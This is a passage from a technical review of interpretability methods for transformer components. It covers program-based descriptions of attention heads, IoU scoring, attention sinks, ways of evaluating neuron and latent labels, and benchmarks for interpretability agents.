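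Testing heads against relations chosen in advance can only reveal operations that someone has thought of. For an open-ended description, Elhelo and Geva find the 30 tokens whose vectors the head's OV circuit lengthens most, relative to their original length. They then show GPT-4o the five tokens that the head most promotes for each, and GPT-4o may answer that there is no pattern. It reported a pattern for 62 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including heads that turn "water" into "Water", complete "inhib" as "inhibition" or move from a period of time to a longer one. In 80 per cent of cases, human raters agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present.

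Each row links an output to the token that caused it, which is the information a list of promoted tokens lacks for copying heads. The method also captures suppression. In GPT-2 XL, 71 heads copy names and 23 suppress them. Like the output-based labels, it misses positional operations and any others that pairs of tokens can't express. It also works less well in early layers, where heads often write information for later layers to use. For example, a previous-token head writes "the token before this one was Aunt", which doesn't predict any token.

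### The trigger of an attention head

The table M comes entirely from the OV circuit, so it doesn't show when a head attends to a token. A literal induction head, a fuzzy induction head and a name mover head could all receive the label "copies [a token]", even though they attend to tokens under different conditions. Telling them apart requires examining the QK circuit.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits weight matrices into smaller pieces according to what each piece reads and writes, and examines attention patterns as well as outputs. One test used a previous-token head in GPT-2 and a sentence beginning "When Mary and John went to the store". Editing one group of pieces weakened the head's attention to the previous token at many positions, most of all from "went" to "John". The paper infers that this head partly detects that a word follows a name. If that holds beyond one sentence,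 even the simple rule "attends to the previous token" has to take into account what the tokens are.

A head may also need more than one trigger. Elhelo and Geva found that, of the heads they could classify, 38 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 11 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B implemented relations from more than one category, such as grammar and factual knowledge. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies singular value decomposition to the QK and OV matrices of individual heads, which separates each matrix into independent directions. In one head it reports three functions: separating meanings, marking important entities and responding to the start of a sequence. Each direction would then need its own trigger, operation and operand, and a single label for the head could at best list them.

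## Describing a component with a program

A functional label in prose can be accurate but ambiguous. The label "When a token recurs, promotes [the token that followed it earlier]" doesn't specify which occurrence counts if there are three, or whether "aunt" matches "Aunt". Someone who writes the same rule as code has to settle both questions before the code will run.

Anyone can run a program on new text and compare its output with the component's actual output. Scoring a prose label requires a language model to work out what the label implies, so a poor score may be due to that model's mistakes. A program's output can also replace the component's output while the network runs. If the network's predictions barely change, either the program has reproduced the parts of the component's output that affect those predictions, or the component has little effect on them.

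### Logical formulas for neurons

An early version of the idea used logical formulas. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, labelled neurons in an image classifier using images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,105 concepts, such as "water" or "blue". They treated a neuron as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest. They scored each concept by its intersection over union (IoU) with those pixels, which is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, a concept covers 150 and they share 50, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25.

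The search then built longer formulas step by step. At each step, it combined its ten best formulas with further concepts, using AND, OR and NOT, and kept the ten that scored highest. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17 and covered tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but not football fields, so the neuron evidently detects sports grounds in general. The mean score over all neurons rose from 0.059 to 0.099, which is a large relative gain but still a poor fit.

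Formulas can express relational triggers too, if the list of basic concepts includes relations. For a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Mu and Andreas added to the list the share of words the two sentences have in common. The main condition in one neuron's formula was an overlap of more than 75 per cent.

Another neuron in that network had a formula with an IoU of 0.586, more than twice the score of each of the three printed beside it, but Mu and Andreas list the neuron's role as unclear. The formula is true whenever the first sentence contains a noun and the second contains none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody", which must be true of most sentence pairs. A condition that nearly always holds will score well on any neuron that is usually active. Attention heads have the same problem on a larger scale.

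### Programs built like transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language called RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The operation `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, much as a QK circuit does. The operation `aggregate` then averages some value over the marked positions, and operations on single positions correspond to MLPs. The textbook induction circuit takes three lines:

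```
previous = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
match    = select(previous, tokens, ==)
copied   = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

In the text "a b c a", the first line gives each position the token before it, so the position of "b" holds "a". At the final "a", the second line marks the position of "b" because it holds "a". The third line returns the token there, "b".

Weiss and colleagues use RASP for tasks that a person could program, such as sorting or checking brackets. They don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in it, since nobody can write one in any other programming language.

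*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Each `select` becomes a QK matrix, each `aggregate` becomes an OV matrix, and every variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. Researchers can compile a known program and check whether an interpretability method recovers it. But the compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. They have no normalization, and their variables share directions only if someone compresses the model afterwards.

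Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that can be converted directly into Python, rather than compiling a program that a person had written. Each head can read only one variable for its query, one for its key and one for its value, and it learns a table of which query values match which key values. Training begins with weighted mixtures of the options and gradually settles on one. On a toy copying task, a two-layer model learned the induction circuit and made no errors. The programs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

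The resulting code is not always easy to read. One previous-token head is written as a list of cases, in which position 2 attends to position 1, position 3 to position 2 and so on, and the reader has to work out the rule. A sorting program ran to about 300 lines and used rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling the first positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. Friedman and colleagues ask whether long programs are easier to understand than ordinary transformers.

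Even readable code can leave out an effect. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, traced the errors of several such programs line by line. One program ranks symbols by how often they occur, and for one input it repeated 4 in second place, where 3 belonged. A head had correctly counted four 4s. Without that head's contribution, the score was 15.894 for 3 and 15.797 for 4. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, which put 4 ahead. "Counts the 4s" describes this head accurately but leaves out the weights that turn the count into an answer, and those weights caused the error.

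All these programs come from models that someone built or trained for the purpose. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers trained in the usual way. They rewrote each model as a RASP-like program that covers every path information can take through the model, then removed lines as long as the output stayed nearly the same. For a four-layer model that finds the most common character in a text, this method reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

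An extraction counted as successful if the program and the model made the same top predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Where a model could handle texts longer than those it was trained on, extraction succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on nine of 14 formal languages. It failed wherever the models failed on longer texts.

These programs describe what a head writes as well as where it attends. However, they would miss entropy neurons, because the method holds the divisor in each normalization step constant, as Baroni and colleagues did. Comparing top predictions would seldom reveal this omission. Huang and colleagues have not tried the method on language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

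### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, give up on describing the whole model and have a language model write a separate program for each attention head. This let them work with GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT, an older model whose tokens can attend in both directions. The procedure has five steps:

1. They run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simply worded stories, and record each head's attention weights.
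2. They keep the largest 2.5 per cent of the weights and list them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, as pairs of tokens with the weight beside each pair.
3. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, writes a Python function that takes in a text and returns a complete matrix of attention weights. The function may call standard tools for parsing grammar. One that doesn't run scores zero.
4. The language model then sees the texts on which its function did best and worst, and writes one revision.
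5. They keep whichever version fits better on texts they had held back.

For a previous-token head, the function could be as short as this (an illustration, using the numerical library NumPy):

```python
def previous_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[0, 0] = 1.0              # the first token can only attend to itself
    for i in range(1, n):
        A[i, i - 1] = 1.0      # every other token attends one place back
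    return A
```

Such a function receives the whole text, so it can look back 2,000 tokens as easily as two. Short windows can still cause problems earlier, when the language model writes the function from the examples in its prompt. The example printed in the paper is a single 11-token sentence with no repeated words, so an induction head would have had nothing to copy.

The set has one program for each of the 1,664 heads in the four models, though the paper's abstract says fewer than 1,000. It cost about $150, or 9 cents per head. At the prices quoted earlier, a label for an SAE latent costs about 1/450 as much, but a model has far fewer heads than an SAE has latents. At 9 cents per head, programs for the roughly 36,000 heads with public pages on Neuronpedia would cost about $3,200.

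### Intersection over union for attention

Attention weights are fractions, so the IoU of two matrices compares them entry by entry:

IoU = Σ min(A(i,j), Â(i,j)) / Σ max(A(i,j), Â(i,j))

Here A is the real matrix, Â is the program's, and both sums run over all pairs of positions. The table shows the calculation for an invented head on the text "Rain fell softly". Each cell lists the attention to "Rain", "fell" and "softly", in that order.

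| Attention from | Real head | Previous-token program | First-token program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| fell | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| softly | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Sum of the smaller values | | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Sum of the larger values | | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| IoU | | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The two programs differ only in the last row, where the first-token program is badly wrong, and it still scores 0.54.

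Every row sums to one in both matrices, so the score depends on a single quantity. If m is the share of attention that the program puts in the right place, then

IoU = m / (2 − m)

For the previous-token program, m is 2.6/3, or 0.87. An IoU of 0.69 means about 82 per cent of the attention is where the program predicts.

Hayes and colleagues report that the best program for each head scored a mean of 69 per cent in GPT-2, 74 per cent in TinyLlama and 79 per cent in Llama-3B. These programs scored higher than ones that attend at random or evenly. BERT was the hardest to fit, which they attribute to its two-way attention. The exact figures are doubtful, because a table in the appendix lists the means for GPT-2 and TinyLlama as 61 and 67 per cent. The appendix also describes the fits in Llama-3B as generally moderate compared with those in GPT-2, which seems inconsistent with Llama-3B having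 the highest mean.

### Putting programs in place of heads

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs capture what the heads do for the model by replacing each head's real attention weights with its program's matrix, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. They found no significant decline on six multiple-choice benchmarks of science and common sense until they had replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads.

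They compared this with two other treatments of the same heads. In one, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a program about grammar for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent by the time 5 to 10 per cent of heads had been replaced. In the other, they deleted each head by setting its contribution to zero, which was worse than using the heads' own programs at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

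Hayes and colleagues conclude from these results that their method almost completely captures the role of up to 30 to 40 per cent of heads. Three things weaken that conclusion: where the best programs came from, what the best-fitted heads do, and which half of a head a program replaces.

### Programs borrowed from other heads

The scores above are for each head's best program in the library. That program was written for a different head in 95.8 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama. Programs written from a head's own attention had a mean IoU with that head of only 0.46 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama.

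In TinyLlama, about one of the 704 heads was fitted best by the program written for it, and the other 99.9 per cent were fitted best by another head's program. Chance would give the same result if every program were equally likely to fit a given head best, so programs had no visible advantage on the heads they were written for. In GPT-2, about six of the 144 heads kept their own program, compared with one expected by chance. Some programs may have lost only to near-duplicates in the library, but most losses in TinyLlama were not close, since switching to the best program raised the mean score by 0.39.

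A program written for one head can still describe another correctly. But in practice, the method works more by matching heads against a list of candidates, as CLIP-Dissect did with common English words, than by studying each head and writing its label. It can therefore find only operations that the language model wrote down for at least one head.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the head finds no match. It often puts nearly all of it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The first token suits this role in models that read from left to right because it can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is the same in every text that begins with the same token. If every text begins with a start marker, a head that attends to that marker writes the same vector whatever the rest of the text contains.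 If the head's OV circuit also shrinks that vector to almost nothing, the head is in effect switched off.

An induction head may attend to the first token for most of a text. Suppose that one does so at 95 per cent of positions and copies at the other 5 per cent. A program that always attends to the first token then has an m of 0.95 and an IoU of about 0.90, although it omits the copying, which is the head's entire function. Including the copying would raise the IoU to 1, a gain of only about 0.1.

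Hayes and colleagues report that programs that attend mainly to the first token approximate a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads well and dominate the early layers, though heads in this category may behave differently on other tokens. They also note that Llama-3B heads within one category can differ considerably, with some attending to the first token most of the time and occasionally doing something else. A functional label should describe that occasional behaviour. Leaving sink attention out of the score, as Oskin's census of Mistral-7B did, would stop it from outweighing other attention.

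Sinks also affect how the replacement experiments should be interpreted. In TinyLlama, deleting heads raised perplexity about as much as replacing them with programs did, up to roughly a quarter of the heads. Hayes and colleagues infer that the heads they replaced first are largely sinks that the model hardly needs. On the benchmarks, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results up to about a third of the heads in TinyLlama and half in GPT-2. Removing the heads therefore preserved those two models' benchmark scores over most or all of the range in which replacing them did. The benchmarks are also imprecise, because each used only 200 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50 per cent a margin of error of about seven points.

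The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, because the programs beat deletion throughout. But deletion, which sets a head's output to zero, is a lenient comparison. A resting head may write a constant vector that later layers rely on, and deletion removes that vector while a first-token program keeps most of it. Replacing each head's output with its average would also preserve the constant, and so would show whether the programs contribute anything more. Hayes and colleagues don't report this test.

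The wrong-category programs are an even easier baseline to beat. Forcing a resting head to attend to ordinary words makes it write content into the residual stream where it would normally write almost nothing, which can do far more damage than deleting the head. The categories were also not cleanly separate, since all three models exceeded the team's limit (an IoU of 0.4) on how similar the average attention patterns of different categories could be.

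Hayes and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Many heads still score below 60 per cent, and many of the high-scoring programs are quite simple. Where accuracy rose slightly after a few replacements, they suspect the gain came only from removing some heads.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

When a program replaces a head's attention weights, the head keeps its own V and O matrices, so the program describes only the QK circuit. Like the induction score, the IoU can't distinguish a head that copies from one that suppresses.

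Elhelo and Geva's table lists what a head writes for each source token but not where the head attends, so it would combine naturally with a program. The program would return the position the head attends to, and the table would give the tokens that the head then promotes or suppresses. Nobody in the work described here has tried this on a large scale.

The programs are also limited because they receive only the text, while a head works from the residual stream, which also holds what earlier layers have computed. For instance, L10H7 responds to a prediction that earlier layers have made. A program could reproduce this only if it contained a fair imitation of GPT-2's first ten layers or received their prediction as an extra input. In the Ivory Coast example, it would also have to account for the information about Zambia that an earlier head had stored at the word "a". Heads that respond to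 what earlier layers have computed probably explain some of the poor fits, although the paper doesn't break them down this way.

### Programs for neurons and SAE latents

A program for a neuron or a latent would return one number per token rather than a matrix. The table suggests how well code would suit four components from earlier sections.

| Component | Condition that code could check | Fit |
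|---|---|---|
| Line-position latent in Claude Haiku 3.5 | between about 35 and 55 characters since the last newline | good |
| "'board' is next by induction" in GPT-2 Small | this token occurred earlier, just before "board" | good, except where "board" would make no sense |
| Entropy neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small | the last few tokens repeat an earlier run | partial, since the neuron can also act on confident predictions elsewhere |
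| Place-name latent | the token is in a list of places | poor, since the list is long and "Reading" is also a verb |

The researchers who found the "board" latent tested it with a simple check similar to the one in the second row. The case for using code is even clearer for counting characters, which an explainer can hardly do by reading excerpts.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derive rules for latents from the weights. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small. For each latent, they looked for pairs of conditions that activate it, one on an earlier token and one on the current token. A single rule almost completely describes one latent in the first layer, which is active when the current token is "then" and "If" appears earlier in the text.

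Other rules require something to be absent. In the paper's illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English", unless the city is Montreal. Texts about Montreal would not be among the strongest exemplars, so an explainer would see Toronto and Vancouver and write a label that covers every Canadian city. Even in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues found signs of absence rules in more than a quarter of the latents. They also found a few counting rules, in which the outcome depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

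The rules fit a majority of latents well, but each latent needed around 100 of them, and the fit was worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, since the rules had to distinguish a latent's strongest activations from random text where the latent was inactive. A hundred rules can predict a latent's activations but still be useless as a label, because someone would have to summarise them, probably in prose.

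### Where prose works better

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes latents with patterns that are a compromise between prose and code. The patterns combine exact strings, all forms of a word, categories of meaning and contexts. A latent that is active on times such as "9 p.m." gets the pattern `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. For latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, these patterns scored about as well as prose labels. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two prose methods. When the explainer was given a new sample of exemplars for the same latent, it wrote an identical pattern 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent and 0 per cent for the two prose methods. This consistency makes duplicate latents easier to find.

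The patterns are not quite programs, because a language model has to judge whether "half past nine" counts as a time. They also describe only the trigger. The pattern language has no element for repetition or position, so for many computational roles the explainer would have to describe the important part in prose, in the free-text context.

Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to read descriptions of latents, written as either patterns or prose, and write phrases that should activate each latent, plus one near miss that should not. The patterns did at least as well as prose for nine of the 12 latents. Extra detail in the prose misled people. One reader took "frequently used to indicate anticipation" as a requirement, when the latent simply responded to "expected to".

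Prose labels were clearly better for two latents. One was active on days of the week within full sentences. Many people who saw only the category "days of the week" wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated it. The prose label mentioned "specific events", so people wrote longer phrases and got stronger activations. Detail that seems unnecessary can therefore supply context that a category name leaves out.

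Code has a similar weakness that is easier to overlook, because a program written from simple stories will return a full attention matrix for a tax return without indicating that its author had no evidence about such texts. A description in words can include "in stories, at least" or state that the trigger is only roughly known.

Prose also suits conditions that are concepts. "Place names" takes two words, while code needs a long list or a trained classifier. Many operations contain such a concept. One could write the fuzzy induction head from Claude Haiku 3.5 as a copying program that calls a function named `rhymes`, which could use a pronunciation dictionary. For the answer selection head, the program would have to call something like `is_relevant`. That name is a concept label as vague as the prose description. The rest of the program would be exact, but nobody has worked out what this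 function should compute.

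## Testing whether a functional label is correct

Researchers test functional labels in four main ways. They check whether a label predicts the component's activations, whether it predicts the component's effects on the output, whether a substitute built from the label can replace the component, and whether the label holds on inputs designed to distinguish it from a rival label.

| Test | A label does well if | Errors the test can miss |
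|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations | it identifies where the component is active | a missing or reversed effect |
| Predicting effects | it identifies which tokens become more or less likely | a wrong trigger |
| Replacement | a substitute that follows it leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged | errors that make no difference to the model on the text used |
| Separating inputs | it is right where a rival label is wrong | errors that both labels share |

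Simulation and detection scores belong in the first row. The copy-suppression-preserving ablation and the replacement of heads with programs belong in the third.

### "Names" and "copies the earlier token"

The hypothetical copying head discussed above is active when a content word recurs, and it promotes the token that followed that word earlier. Two candidate labels are "names" and "copies the earlier token", the second being short for the full rule.

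Suppose 1,000 tokens of news contain 50 names, 40 of which are repeats. The head is active on those 40 and on five other repeated words. The label "names" covers 40 of the 45 active tokens and wrongly includes ten first mentions. If predictions and activations are either on or off, their correlation is 0.84, whereas the vast majority of the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL scored below 0.8. "Copies the earlier token" would score 1 with a perfect simulator, but a real one would have to detect every repetition to reach that score, so the two labels could easily score about the same.

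The sentence "Priya filled the kettle before Tomasz emptied the kettle" can test whether "names" or "copying" is the better label for an attention head. If "names" is correct, the head should be active on "Priya" and "Tomasz", but if "copying" is correct, it should be active only on the second "kettle".

The sentence can also be used to test the head's effect. A copying head should make "before" more likely at the second "kettle", whereas a head that suppresses repetition would make it less likely. The label "names" couldn't be tested by replacing the head, because it doesn't specify what a substitute should write.

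A single sentence cannot rule out other labels, such as "kitchen equipment", so the test needs many sentences with the same structure and different words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) automates part of this work. A language model receives a latent's top tokens and some activating passages, proposes a hypothesis, and then writes counterexamples meant to refute it. The method can rule out only the alternatives that its counterexamples test.

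### Scores that miss an overly broad label

The label "names" is too broad because it includes first mentions, and too narrow because it leaves out the kettle. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which activation scores detect each kind of error.

In their example, a neuron is active on pets. The test images show two dogs and a cat, which activate it, and a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, which do not. The label "animal" has a recall (the share of active inputs that fit the label) of 1, even though it also fits the three inactive images. The label "dog" has a precision (the share of inputs fitting the label that are active) of 1, even though it leaves out the cat. Only "pet" scores 1 on intersection over union, the measure used earlier for logical formulas.

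They then tested 18 scores on real neurons. They took the correct label for each neuron and either randomly removed half of the inputs it covered or roughly doubled them by adding others at random. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Correlation over the whole dataset fell in both for more than 99 per cent of neurons. Intersection over union and F1, which combines precision and recall, also passed.

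Correlation failed when half the test inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations and half were random. The added inputs then lowered its score for only 60 per cent of neurons. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive inputs, fell for 54 per cent. Detection scoring has the same form. Suppose a latent is active in one excerpt in a thousand, and its label also fits another one in a thousand where the latent is inactive. A hundred random inactive excerpts have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one that exposes the mistake.

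*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* makes a similar argument about the GPT-4 labels. OpenAI scored each label on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts will include it about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the wrong label will nearly always get a perfect score.

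The paper therefore tested 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8 in a different way. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each label, and the researchers placed them in sentences. They also searched a corpus for strings that activated the labelled neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted. Only 64 per cent of the fitting strings activated the neuron, and only 50 per cent of the activating strings fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". The test counted any activation above zero, however weak, which may explain some of the unexpected activations.

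Better sampling can fix some of these problems at a reasonable cost. In a crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that having people check one label against every image in a dataset would cost about $600. They instead oversampled the images likely to matter and gave each a correspondingly smaller weight, which cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30. Similarly, if a text pipeline picked repeated words a hundred times too often, each would count for a hundredth. This would correctly estimate the correlation over the whole corpus, but in the news example that correlation is still 0.84 for "names", so testers would still need separating inputs.

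### FIND: functions with known answers

To test whether a method writes correct labels, researchers need components whose function they already know. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions to serve as artificial components. The agent labelling a function can't see its code and can only choose inputs, run the function and read the outputs. It then writes a description and, for some functions, a program.

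The benchmark has four types of function:

- 1,000 numeric functions, such as ax + b. Some have added noise, and some return random values in one interval.
- 1,000 string functions, such as reversing a word or moving its last letter one place along the alphabet. Seventy per cent combine several operations.
- 200 concept functions, which return how closely a word relates to a subject such as road transport. Sixty of these respond to either of two subjects.
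- Relations, such as country to capital, some of which return "undefined" for one region.

The table gives success rates for GPT-4, the best agent. In the matching test, a judge reads the description and picks which of three input-output pairs it fits, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. In the last column, the agent started with ready-made examples and then ran its own experiments.

| Function | Test | Own inputs only | Examples first |
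|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | program's error is small | 33% | not tested |
| String | program's outputs match exactly | 23% | not tested |
| String | matching | 82% | not tested |
| Concept | matching | 56% | 89% |
| Relation | matching | 78% | 92% |

The two results for strings show how much a description's score depends on the test. Suppose a function replaces the last letter of a word with the next letter of the alphabet and then reverses the word, turning "apple" into "flppa". A program that only reverses the word would return "elppa" and fail. But a judge who read the description "reverses the word" would still pick "flppa" as the function's output over "APPLE" or "bpple". The overall failure rate of 48 per cent that Schwettmann and colleagues report for the best agent therefore depends heavily on how descriptions are scored.

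When GPT-4 had to choose all its own test inputs, it identified string operations more accurately than concepts. Almost any word shows what a reversing function does, but an agent could try dozens of common words without finding one related to arachnids. Giving GPT-4 examples largely solved that problem. An agent that runs experiments may therefore have an advantage in labelling components that perform operations, since exemplars describe these poorly.

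An agent that runs experiments can still misread the results. One numeric function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6, but reported that the drop occurred between −6 and 0. Agents also missed small exceptions, such as an interval in which a function behaved differently.

Later work still uses hidden functions but does not always test the descriptions as strictly. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) gave GPT-4o ten observations of a hidden system and allowed it up to 50 queries. For programs and formal languages, a judge compared the wording of the answer with the true description instead of checking whether the two produced the same outputs. The string results in FIND are a reason to report both comparisons.

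### Agents that analyse circuits

FIND's functions stand alone, whereas a real component takes its input from earlier layers and has much of its effect through later ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that other researchers had already explained in real models. A circuit is a set of heads and MLPs that together perform a task.

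| Task | Model | Components | Published groups | Swap score: published | Agent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient in a sentence with two names | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.28 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
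| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.28 |
| Which object is in which box | Llama 7B | 64 heads | 4 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.24 |

For each component, the agent could examine attention patterns, apply the logit lens, write new prompts and replace activations with those from another prompt. It used these methods 14 times on average before settling on a description. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to a published one.

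The agent often agreed with the published accounts, though rarely completely. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results and ran no experiments, did the same. Being able to run experiments did not consistently increase agreement.

This could mean that experiments add little, but agreement with published findings is also a poor measure of skill. When the researchers asked Claude about the two-name circuit in GPT-2, it listed heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the published findings. For the task with boxes, Claude showed no direct recall but guessed an algorithm close to the published one. Some agreement can also come from chance, because a judge choosing between two published groups, as in the greater-than task, will be right half the time by guessing.

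To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for the GPT-2 two-name task with scrambled ones. Performance hardly changed at moderate noise but fell sharply once scrambled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mix, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. Performance may have held up at moderate noise because Claude relied on memory or because it could still recognise the pattern.

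An agent that disagrees with an earlier label is not always wrong. Earlier work had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

The swap scores in the table avoid published answers altogether. The researchers exchanged the QK circuits of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then did the same with the OV circuits. Heads that do the same job should be nearly interchangeable. If a is a head's average distance from others in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is

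(b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.5. The published groups did better than random ones on all five tasks, and the agent's groups usually fell in between. But the score doesn't depend on the wording of the labels, so a correct group of copying heads would get the same score if its label were "suppresses repetition".

Like FIND, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses test cases with known answers, but it takes them from actual transformers. It uses 84 small models trained so that particular components carry out the steps of a known program. People assigned each of the 163 components one of five roles, such as "aggregator" for a component that gathers information across positions, and wrote a short description of it.

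One agent observes a component, proposes a role and tests the proposal by intervening. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it chose the correct role for 79 per cent of components. Always answering "mapper", the most common role, would have scored 44 per cent. Descriptions were harder to get right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means partly correct, and it also identified the whole circuit's task 83 per cent of the time.

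Most failures occurred when the agents tried to test their ideas. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52 per cent of its code ran without errors. Claude's code ran 93 per cent of the time, but its tests often addressed only part of the hypothesis.

Skipping the tests reduced the scores surprisingly little. Claude's accuracy on roles fell from 79 to 73 per cent, and GPT-5.4's description score fell from 0.46 to 0.45. On a subset of 31 circuits, the general-purpose agent Claude Code identified the task as often as the specialised agent, although it intervened on the model in only 15 of them. As in the study by Haklay and colleagues, scoring the final answer gives an agent little credit for testing it.

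Those tests may matter more in naturally trained models, where misleading evidence is common. Khan and colleagues also had language models describe the ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Claude described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small models, got only one right. It often described a signal that accompanied the answer as a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results show that success on tidy circuits may not carry over to naturally trained models.

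### The line width head

Even a label that passes every test on one task may describe only part of a component. The line width head is in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers first studied it on text with fixed-width lines, where it attends from one newline to the previous one and helps to work out how long the line is. When Luger and colleagues looked at its strongest activity in general text, they found three behaviours:

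- From a newline, it attends to an earlier newline.
- In years that the tokenizer splits, it attends from the last three digits to the first. In "1776", it attends from "776" to "1".
- In long words that the tokenizer splits, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers examined. To check that the head itself treats the cases differently, they plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which each varied most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers regard such plots only as a source of hypotheses, because a visible difference may not affect the attention score.

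Both the attention patterns for years and the latents that contributed to individual scores suggested a simple rule covering 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried years one at a time in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

An ordinary test could easily have missed this limit. The simple rule is wrong for 13 of the 1,000 years, so a test of 20 years chosen at random would miss all 13 about 77 per cent of the time. A test on real text would expose the error more often if the text mentions the 1990s more than the 1190s. Luger and colleagues do not explain the limit.

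For the answer selection head, general text suggested one broader rule rather than splitting the narrow label into unrelated parts. The rule for the same-set suppression head, by contrast, was clear in sentences built to test it but much harder to recognise in ordinary examples. Inputs built for a test can establish that a component follows a rule without showing how much of its activity the rule explains.

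### One label, three labels or a different unit

A single label for the line width head would have to describe something its behaviours share. "Attends to an earlier piece of a split word or number" could cover both years and split words, but it should apply to 1990 as well as to 1976, and the head stops at 1986. The separate clusters are also evidence against this label, and newlines would need their own rule in any case.

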